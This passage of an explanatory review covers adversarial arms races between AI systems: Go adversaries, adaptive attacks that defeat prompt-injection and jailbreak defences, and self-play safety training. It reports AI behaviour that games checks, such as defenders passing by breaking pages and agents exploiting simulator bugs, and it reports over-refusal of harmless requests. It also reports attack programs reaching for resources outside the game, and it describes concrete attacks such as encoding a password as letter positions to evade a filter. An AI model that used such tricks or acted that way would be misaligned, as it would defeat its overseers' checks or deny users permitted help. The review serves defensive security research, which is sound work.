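This arms race is simplified because earlier winners stay fixed, so no program can adapt to the one that beat it. Sakana AI's own summary, *Digital Red Queen*, describes the method as a deliberately minimal version of earlier ones. It suggests that future work could let many programs adapt at the same time, as they would in the real world.

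### How far such a race can be foreseen

The 96 runs started from different programs, but their winners behaved more and more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues measured a program's behaviour by its scores against each of the human programs, and these scores came to vary less between runs. The code stayed as varied as before when compared using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

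Programs could be expected to settle somewhat within each run, because each new opponent matters less as the list of past opponents grows. The researchers had not expected separate runs to become more alike. The rules of Core War may partly explain this. Programs with many threads tended to do best, probably because an opponent has to stop every thread, and that advantage doesn't depend much on the opponent.

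A program's success could also be partly predicted from its code. The researchers fitted a linear model that used a program's embedding to predict its generality, the share of human programs it would beat or tie. On programs kept back for testing, the model accounted for about 46% of the variation (R² = 0.461). This is surprisingly good, since a small change in the code can reverse the outcome of a battle and measuring generality directly takes 317 sets of simulated battles.

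These findings suggest that arms races between AI systems are partly predictable. Someone who had watched many runs could have predicted that the next one would produce more general programs, and something about which opponents they would beat, without knowing what the code would look like. If real attacks evolved in the same way, defences that recognise particular pieces of code would have limited use, but predictions about an attack's effects might be more reliable.

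But the predictions would be rough. The convergence was so weak that it showed up only in averages over many runs, and the fitted trend implied that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. "Behaviour" here also refers only to a program's scores, and two programs with the same scores could have won in different ways, one by bombing and the other by copying itself. A defender might therefore know roughly how often an attacker would succeed but still not know what to look for.

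All 96 runs also used the same language model, which may have made them converge. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) ran the same method with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shared their winning programs. The mixed group filled 80.6% of the cells in the behaviour grid, compared with 63.0% for one model working alone and 59.0% for four copies of the same model. The total number of model calls was almost the same in each case. This suggests that relying on one model narrows what a search finds. Donaghy and Rastogi did not test whether separate runs converged, so runs with different models might converge too. Real attackers and defenders use many different models, so a forecast based on one model could miss much of what they do.

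### Language models writing both sides

Before Digital Red Queen, *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) had language models write competing programs for both sides of a game. It compared three versions of the method. The simplest kept one program per side and had the model try to improve it after each contest. The second collected programs that differed from one another, regardless of how well they played. The third combined the two, keeping a new program if it was unlike the others or if it beat the one it most resembled. As a control, the model wrote one program after another without seeing any results.

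The first game was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly chases a slower but more agile evader. GPT-4o wrote programs using methods from many parts of computer science, such as predicting the opponent's position and searching through possible future moves. The best programs matched or beat ones designed by people. But competition may have added little, since the control also produced strong pursuers and the differences between the champions could have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that the model already knew good solutions from textbooks and public code.

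#### A password game

In the second game, Gandalf, an attacker tries to make a language model reveal a secret password. The model, GPT-4o mini, has seven levels of defence. Some levels check the model's replies for the password, and others check the attacker's message for signs that it is asking for one. Level 7 combines these checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the attacks, each consisting of a message and code to extract the password from the reply.

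All three versions of the method found attacks that beat levels 1 to 6. One attack asked for the password as a list of numbers giving each letter's place in the alphabet, which got past the check for the password in the reply. Another told the model that it had misheard a nonsense word and asked what the word might have been, and the model suggested the password. No attack beat level 7, where a single attack had to get past every kind of check. Unlike in Car Tag, the control did badly and never beat level 5 or 6, so the attacks on those levels depended on learning from failed attempts.

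The researchers then had the model write new defences and tested them against 18 of the successful attacks. A defence also had to answer harmless questions correctly, so it couldn't pass by blocking everything. Within ten attempts, the model had written defences that stopped all 18 attacks, and this time the control did too. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close security holes as soon as attackers found them.

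That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The attackers faced a fixed set of defences, and the new defences faced a fixed set of attacks. The attackers never had a chance to respond to the new defences, so the experiment can't show whether the defenders would have stayed ahead.

### Are the new strategies just bugs?

The results of these experiments partly reflect faults in the simulators. Besides riding boxes, the hide-and-seek agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders fled the play area behind a shield of boxes. Kumar and colleagues had to modify their Core War simulator because the language model's programs exploited it, for example by making numbers grow extremely large. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the hide-and-seek agents' use of simulator bugs among 26 first-hand accounts of AI behaviour. The accounts were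 chosen for being surprising, so the collection does not measure how common such behaviour is.

Many new strategies, however, involve no bug. Building a shelter and climbing over its wall are ordinary uses of boxes and ramps. In the same collection, David Silver of DeepMind describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself for 40 days. Go has exact rules and no faulty physics to exploit. The program rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners of the board, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top human players now study those new sequences.

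Some evolved strategies also work outside the simulator. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used language models to rewrite programs for a three-a-side game of capture the flag on water, adding each new champion to the set of opponents. The best version won 61.7% of its games against five held-out opponents. A comparable system that trained only against fixed opponents won 78.0% of its games against those opponents but only 34.2% against the held-out ones. The evolved programs included tactics missing from the handwritten programs the search started with, such as simulating 23 possible headings 1.5 seconds ahead before choosing one. At a competition in 2026, one evolved strategy came first on real hardware and third in simulation, so its success did not depend on flaws in a simulator.

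This experiment is less convincing as evidence that competition produced the new tactics. Looking ahead over possible headings is an established method in robotics, and the language model may have learned it before the experiment. When Li and colleagues stopped adding champions to the set of opponents, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450, but they tried this only once, so the difference could have been chance.

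The usual reply to the sceptic is that real software has bugs too, and that finding them is an attacker's job. This is a good reply when the attacker trains on the software it will later attack, but a weaker one when it trains in a simulation, because the flaws it learns to exploit may not exist in the real system. For example, someone standing on a real box can't move it by pulling on it. Similarly, an attacker trained on an imperfect copy of a company's network could learn tricks that fail on the real one.

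Attackers can also go beyond the game without exploiting a bug. In the password game, some of the attack programs tried to download extra language-processing models from Hugging Face. One was written to ask for synonyms of the password and use a downloaded model to work out which word connected them. Downloading a model is normal for a program, but the game's designers had not intended it as a way to play. The attempts failed because the researchers ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access.

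## Why success against one opponent does not carry over to others

Competition corrects a system's mistakes only in the situations that its opponents create. A neural network still produces an output in every other situation, but its mistakes there have never led to a defeat, so they remain uncorrected. These blind spots help explain why the Core War programs that evolved against one fixed opponent did badly against most others.

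A good record against one opponent can make a worse strategy look better. In the two-asset game, a defender that learns against an attacker that always strikes A, the asset worth 3, ends up always watching A and loses nothing. An equilibrium defender, which watches A three quarters of the time, would lose 0.75 per round to the same attacker. But if the attacker switches to B, it earns 1 per round from the defender that always watches A and 0.75 from the equilibrium defender.

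A strategy's exploitability is the amount by which the best response to it beats the value of the game. It is 0.25 for the defender that always watches A and zero for the equilibrium defender. Nobody can calculate the best response in a game as large as Go, so researchers freeze a system, train an opponent against it and measure how often the opponent wins. This gives only a minimum estimate of exploitability, since a better opponent may exist.

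### How coevolution fails

Both sides in an arms race can keep adapting to each other without either getting better in general. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020), a survey of evolved attacks and defences, lists four ways this happens, including the cycling described earlier and overspecialisation, in which a competitor learns to beat some opponents and neglects the rest.

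Forgetting happens when a competitor loses the ability to beat an opponent it used to beat. Suppose a mail filter's current opponents have all stopped sending infected attachments. A change that ruins the filter's attachment check doesn't hurt its performance against them, so selection doesn't remove the change, and the check may no longer work when infected attachments come back.

The remaining failure is disengagement, in which one side gets so far ahead that scores no longer separate better competitors from worse ones. If every attack fails, all the attackers score zero, and selection can't favour an attack that nearly worked over a hopeless one. The defenders all get full marks, so they stop improving too. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that disengagement is more likely when the problem favours one side, and overspecialisation when there are several objectives. Network security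 often favours one side and involves several objectives.

Disengagement can also make a weak defence look strong in a test. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried to test it with an attacker that learns from reward. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

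Competition therefore does not always produce lasting progress. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) remarked that earlier experiments with competing populations had shown no long-term progress overall. The Core War runs have since shown some progress, as their winners gradually did better against human-written programs they had not faced before.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

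An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail, whether or not it plays well against others. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such policies against simulated robots that play simple sports. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept one robot's policy fixed at a time and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of that number. The new opponent could observe the robot's actions but not its weights.

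In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained through self-play won 47% of the time. A new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers gave the runner a fixed, typical position for the blocker instead of the real one. The blinded runner beat the strange blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The strange blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity alone did not explain its wins, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

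Retraining the runner against the strange blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal one. Training against both blockers reduced the forgetting. Gleave and colleagues then attacked the retrained runners in the same way and found new blockers that won at least as often as the original. These lay on the ground and tripped the runner. The retraining still helped somewhat, because the new blockers had to physically get in the runner's way instead of just confusing it.

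These robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have reflected a lack of skill. Go offered a better test.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. The researchers trained adversaries on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights.

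The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules that computer programs use. Wang and colleagues easily fixed this by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

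The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won over 97% of games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. Even with ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

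Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used for KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. No single ranking by strength fits all three results.

Exploiting the weakness takes far fewer resources than finding it did. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. Other people have used the ring attack to beat several other leading Go programs. An attacker could therefore look for a blind spot in a system that anyone can download, then exploit the same blind spot in a private system.

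### Three attempted repairs

Go should be an easy place to fix such a weakness because legal moves are limited, the programs are far better than people, and a beginner can learn to counter the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend it against the ring attack by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new one that won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, which examined 512 positions per move. Training the new adversary took 6% of the computation used to train that version. This adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, rather than using a ring attack. Another adversary used the ring attack with a bigger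 ring. It beat the May 2024 version 56% of the time even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

For the second repair, the researchers ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved program. The final version still lost 59% of games to the last adversary at 4,096 positions per move. Forgetting was not the cause, because each version, given a moderate amount of search, beat nearly all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A separate adversary, trained with 5% of the program's computation and never against the intermediate versions, also learned a ring attack and beat the final version 81% of the time at 512 positions per move.

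The arms race made the program harder to beat. The separate adversary won only 4% of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the repair also weakened the program against the version of KataGo it had started from, which beat it in 66% of their games.

The third repair was to replace the neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to an adversary that they had adapted to it. The attack took more computation than the defence because they had trained the transformer only briefly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined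 the two types of network. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions.

Having largely ruled out the type of network as the cause, the researchers suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They also found that protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that in their arms race the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, adds that the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. If finding attacks took less computation, a program could train against many more of them, which might be enough to protect it against new ones. So far, each repair has trained the program to handle particular rings of stones, but it has not learned the general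 principle that an amateur grasps from a few examples.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Developers of guardrails and other defences for language models often test them on a fixed list of known attacks, which is called a static evaluation. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker designs or optimises attacks against the particular defence and changes its approach after each failure. A defence can pass a static evaluation and still be weak, just as the Go program stopped losing to the original adversary after a little retraining but kept the same weakness.

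*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for twelve published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection. The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. One follows the model's gradients, another trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third has a language model propose variations and keeps the most promising. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

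| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Adds text that marks or repeats the real task, or discourages harmful replies | Over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
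| Secret checks: Data Sentinel, MELON | Tests for manipulation in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | Every case for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, had reported 2% on a static benchmark, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhan and colleagues (2025), whose adaptive attacks got past each of eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that success rates rose for every type of defence it examined when the attacks became adaptive.

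The success rates do not predict how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation, and when they attacked filters they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A company can hide that score and suspend an account after repeated failures. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break, and that a defence which falls to a day of ordinary computing was never secure. They also accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Readers can't use the rates to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences.

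On a selected subset of cases, the human competitors succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time, so the search missed weaknesses that people could find. The result compares the combined efforts of a crowd with one search method, so it doesn't show that a typical person was the better attacker.

Blind spots are also harder to define for language models than for Go programs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that an attack on a language model can be almost any text, and that whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model. A defence that used the same model as its filter would get a perfect score, even if the filter missed many harmful replies. However, Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that stopping jailbreaks could be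 simpler than older problems in the field, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour. A Go program, by contrast, has to choose a move in every position.

#### Stronger defences and stronger attackers in 2026

Some newer defences have held up better. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to identify what caused an agent's action so that it can block actions caused by injected text. Its developers tested it with an attack method adapted from Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded 6.56% of the time with a Gemini model and 9.84% with a Llama model. More attempts helped the attacker against older defences but not against AttriGuard. This is much better evidence than a static test, but the developers ran the attack themselves, and in the earlier study people succeeded where automated search failed.

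*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer contest in which an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each reply before it reached the user, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But not every check on replies is safe. In the password game described earlier, an attack got past one by asking for the password as numbers.

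By late 2026, many of the older tests no longer challenged the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks reused from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. People had adapted those attacks to earlier models, but reusing them on a newer model makes the test static, because the attacks are not adjusted to the new target.

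Kurakin and colleagues then attacked several models with teams of language-model agents that shared notes as they searched. Even the most robust model remained vulnerable to the strongest attackers, and every model's resistance fell substantially as the attackers became more capable. A defence can therefore become weaker without changing, because better attackers become available. The injected instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not pass the test just by recognising danger. The researchers had switched off the separate protections that normally surround Gemini, so the results apply only to the models, not to the products built on them.

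### Does an adaptive defence close the gap?

In the studies described so far, the victim stayed fixed while the attacker learned. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) lets the defence learn too. The attacker tries to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label while changing the image as little as possible. It receives only the label, so it has to send many similar images. The defence looks for runs of similar images and answers suspicious ones with the second most likely label, which misleads the attacker.

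The researchers used two existing attacks. BAGS tries random variations, and HSJA estimates which direction of change will help. In the learning versions, reinforcement learning adjusts the settings of the attack or the defence. These are the success rates on one set of images after 5,000 queries:

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learning | None | 100% | 100% |
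| Fixed | Fixed | 0% | 7% |
| Learning | Fixed | 93% | 85% |
| Fixed | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Trained, then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Trained, then frozen | Learning | 0% | 0% |
| Learning | Learning at the same time (attack's best result) | 5% | 23% |

The fixed defence would have looked nearly perfect if tested only against the fixed attacks, but attacks that could learn usually succeeded against it. In each pairing, the side that learned last did better, though the attacker's success rate recovered less against the trained defence than it had against the fixed one. Over successive rounds, the success rates rose and fell before levelling off. With the defence in place, accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of its original level.

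Learning therefore closed most of the gap against these two attacks, but the protection carried over only partly to attacks the defence had not trained on. Other researchers had adapted HSJA and BAGS to evade this kind of defence. The adapted BAGS failed both before and after Tsingenopoulos and colleagues retrained their defence against the adapted HSJA. The adapted HSJA succeeded 50% of the time before that retraining, exactly as often as against an older defence that doesn't learn, and 5% of the time afterwards.

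The levelling off also depends on both sides having a fixed set of choices. The defence learned to adjust a single number, which sets how similar two images must be to count as suspicious, and the attacks adjusted a few settings and a list of image transformations. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues distinguished this tuning from inventing a new way to get round a defence, which they considered too hard to automate. Language models now automate some of that invention. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agents wrote their own attacks.

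Training a language model against an adaptive attacker gives a similarly mixed result. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together, then tested the defender against three established jailbreaking methods. The success rates of the two methods that write readable prompts, as the training attacker did, fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. The third method's rate, which relies on a different kind of search, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. A rival training method did slightly better against that attack, at 23.4%, but much worse against the other two. The defender was better protected against all three methods, but most against those that resembled the training attacker.

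A new defence can also become a target. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes programs that attacked and defended simulated robots, adapting to each other over eight generations. New attacks beat old defences, countermeasures partly restored protection, and some failures persisted. By the fifth and sixth generations, the attacks had begun to target the new defence as well as the robot's original software. The researchers ran the process only once for each of two robots, so they can't say how often this happens. But a test of the undefended robot could not have revealed these attacks, because they exploited code that the defence had added.

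## What happens when language-model attackers and defenders are adapted against each other

Several research groups have let language-model attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Some train the models, which changes their weights, while others change only the prompts, rules or program code around them. Both approaches have produced defences that stop attacks not used during adaptation, but also shortcuts that score well without improving safety. There is much weaker evidence that either approach produces strategies new to the experimenters.

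### What passes between the sides in a round

#### Changing the weights

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model as both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, which may be harmful or harmless. As attacker, the model writes out its reasoning and then rewrites the request, either to hide the harm in a harmful one or to make a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it sees only the rewritten request, reasons privately and then replies.

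A separate judge model classifies whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender loses reward for a harmful reply, and the attacker gains the same amount. The defender also gains reward for answering harmless requests and loses reward for refusing them, so it can't maximise its reward by refusing everything. After each batch of rounds, training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely in both roles.

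Liu and colleagues prove that if this contest reached equilibrium, the defender would reply safely to every possible request. In the idealised game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. If any request drew an unsafe reply, an attacker could hold the defender to −1 by sending it every time, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well. But the defender could then improve its score to at least 0 by refusing every request, so the two would not be at equilibrium.

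The proof describes an equilibrium but does not show that training reaches one. Two models trained against each other may instead cycle around it indefinitely. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so a defender that refused every request would count as safe.

Other projects train separate models for attack and defence. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained attackers against teams of three agents that also had to solve mathematics problems. The attackers were first trained on about 4,000 examples of jailbreaks so that their early attacks would be strong enough for both sides to learn from. The attackers' reward depended on the team's final answer, while each defender's reward also depended on its own reply. *CHASE* (2026) updates the two sides in turn, and neither has access to the other's weights or internal state.

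#### Changing the code or the rules

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a red agent attack a web application and a blue agent repair it. Both agents used Gemini 3.0 Flash, without any changes to its weights. The application was a pharmacy management system running in an isolated container, and the researchers selected ten flaws in it for the test.

In each round, the attacker has up to 30 turns to explore the application, plan a break-in and run commands to carry it out. It then writes a report that names the vulnerable file, quotes the faulty code, explains the cause and gives the steps for repeating the attack. The defender receives this report and the source code. It finds the fault, edits the code, restarts the application and checks the repair. If the first repair fails, it can try up to three more times.

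The next round starts from the repaired application, and only its code carries over. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, and nobody tells the attacker what the defender changed, so the attacker can discover the repair only by probing the new version. The contest stops after five rounds, or earlier if progress stalls.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues set a jailbreaker against a guardrail. The guardrail checks each message against written rules before it reaches Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which they chose partly for its weak built-in safety. For each harmful request, the jailbreaker can refine its strategy three times and make ten attempts each time. The defender then uses GPT-4o mini to look for common patterns in the successful jailbreaks and write more general rules. The researchers test the new rules on harmless requests, and the jailbreaker faces the updated guardrail in the next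 round.

### Protection that carries over to new attacks

#### Code and rules

In the web application, the defence success rate started below that of a comparison system with defending agents but no attacker to supply reports. It overtook the comparison system's rate in the third round, at 80%, and reached 90% in the fifth. Successful exploits rose from 5 to 7 over the same five rounds, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the attacker improving too.

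The count of exploits can't support that interpretation, because it is cumulative. An exploit from the first round still counts in the fifth, even if the defender has since repaired the flaw. The attacker found two more exploits in the next four rounds, but it might have found the same two by spending that time on the original application.

The 90% figure also comes from only ten flaws, nine of which were defended, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%. That interval assumes that the ten results are independent, which they may not be, because all the flaws are in one application. A flaw counts as defended whenever the attack fails and the application still works, even if the attacker never found a way to exploit it. There were only seven exploits in total, so at least two of the nine defended flaws had probably never been exploited. Huang and colleagues acknowledge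 that the method needs testing on a larger and more varied set.

By the fourth round, the guardrail was stopping 45% of the jailbreaker's requests, up from none, and each successful attack took an average of 11.09 attempts, up from 1.50. Later versions of the guardrail also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules had not displaced the old ones.

Huang and colleagues also tested the final guardrail on four outside collections of jailbreak prompts. It stopped 99% of the prompts in one collection, JailbreakBench, but the original guardrail had already stopped 96%. Against an attacker that adapts, the final guardrail's rate was 45%, and such gaps between static and adaptive tests are common.

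#### A moving opponent compared with a fixed one

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with ordinary safety training, in which the defender learns from a fixed set of requests. Both kinds of training included examples of ordinary conversation to keep the models useful. The table gives results for two of their models.

| Test | Model | Before training | Fixed data | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
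| Harmful replies to disguised requests, WildJailbreak | Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Harmful replies to disguised requests, HarmBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Harmful replies to "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | Qwen2.5 14B | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
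| Harmless requests answered, though phrased to look harmful | Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

Self-play had its clearest advantage on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the plain requests for training. On the other two tests of harmful replies, it was slightly better in one case and about level in the rest. The comparison also favours self-play for reasons unrelated to adaptation. The fixed data seem to have consisted of plain requests, while the self-play defender also trained on disguised ones and on 50% more samples. Some of its advantage may come from training on disguised requests, whether or not they were adapted to the defender.

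The self-play models also resisted adaptive attacks better. On the Qwen model, the success rate of PAIR, a method that keeps refining a prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. But Liu and colleagues compared these results only with the original models, so they don't show whether training against an adapting opponent gave better protection than training against a fixed one.

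Pan and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because their fixed opponent also used disguised attacks, drawn from an unchanging pool. Training against attackers that kept learning cut the success rate by 12% for one type of attack and only marginally for the other two. Task performance improved by up to 4%.

The teams' final answers were often safer than their agents' behaviour. In one test, attackers inserted malicious messages into a team in which every agent could talk to every other. The final answer was harmful in 3.33% of cases, but 45% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point. A user who sees only the answer would be fairly well protected, but an agent with access to files or email could do damage before the team answered.

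In the largest experiment of this kind, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red to write prompt injections, using about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In each round, the attacker may edit one thing the defender will read, such as an email or a search result. It can test drafts on the defender and see the responses before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the injection works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the user's task.

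In smaller controlled runs, Wallace and colleagues compared training the attacker alongside the defender with using attackers whose weights stayed fixed, including some that could revise their attacks after seeing the defender's response. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests when the attacker was also being trained. This is better evidence that continuing to train the attacker helps the defender, since some of the fixed-weight attackers could also adapt within a round.

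OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6, keeping back whole datasets and types of task for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. In a recreation of a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time, even with repeated access to the model. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, so its improvement over them can't be attributed to this training alone.

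### Defences that keep updating in use

Training against an opponent usually ends before a model goes into use. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps learning from attacks after that, without any change to its weights. After each task, a judge reads the full record of the agent's actions. If any were harmful, the system writes a policy that describes the weakness, the signs to look for and the right response. Before the next task, the system adds the most relevant policies to the agent's prompt. Related policies share a more general parent rule, which may cover attack variants that the specific policies don't describe.

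Le and colleagues tested the updating defence with two attack methods that refine their prompts in response to the defence. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the updating defence cut X-Teaming's success rate from 50% to 7.8%, while the best of four fixed defences cut it to 35.2%. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 17.8% with the updating defence and to 79.7% with the best fixed one. The advantage was much smaller on two models that already resisted more attacks. On GLM 5.2, for example, X-Teaming succeeded 8.5% of the time against the updating defence and 10.1% against the best fixed one.

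Continual updating accounts for only part of the defence's benefit. In one run, the researchers stopped the system from writing new policies after the first 100 harmful requests and continued the attack. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen policies and 9.4% when the system kept learning, so most of the benefit came from policies written during the first 100 requests. But the attack method stayed the same throughout, and continued learning should matter more when attackers change methods. Le and colleagues expect the stored policies to work less well against attacks very different from earlier ones.

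An advantage of written policies over training is that a new rule need not erase an old one. Training that changes a defender's weights can make it forget how to resist earlier attacks. *DACE* (2026) measures this forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of those attacks, and counters it by mixing stored attacks back into the defender's training.

### Shortcuts

#### Fixes that break the service

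A defender can stop an attack on a web page by deleting the page. Huang and colleagues therefore measured defence success in two ways. "True" success means that the attack fails and the application still works. Their formula for "fake" success counts every failed attack, including the true successes. The disruption rate is fake success minus true success. If nine attacks out of ten fail, but three of those nine fail because the defender broke the page, then fake success is 90%, true success is 60% and disruption is 30%.

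Disruption stayed at zero in every round of the contest between attacker and defender. In the comparison system without an attacker, it peaked at 60%. Even with only ten cases, that would be a large difference if the cases were independent, but a single bad edit to a shared file could break several pages at once.

Huang and colleagues found in the logs that the attacker's reports showed the defender exactly where the fault was, which kept it from making sweeping changes to the code. The contest also used 18% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), mostly because the defender had less to search.

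This explanation makes the result weaker evidence for co-adaptation. The comparison system had neither an opponent nor detailed bug reports, and reports from an ordinary scanner might have worked just as well. A separate test of whether the application still worked detected the damage. The attacks alone could not have done so, because every exploit fails against a deleted page. An organisation that scored its defender system only by failed attacks would therefore reward it for deleting pages.

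#### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model against an adapting attacker can cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses requests it should answer. Liu and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 by self-play without private reasoning. After training, it answered 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.4%. A defender trained on fixed data answered 95.2% of them. The self-play model still answered 98.5% of plainly worded harmless requests, so a test with only those would have missed the problem.

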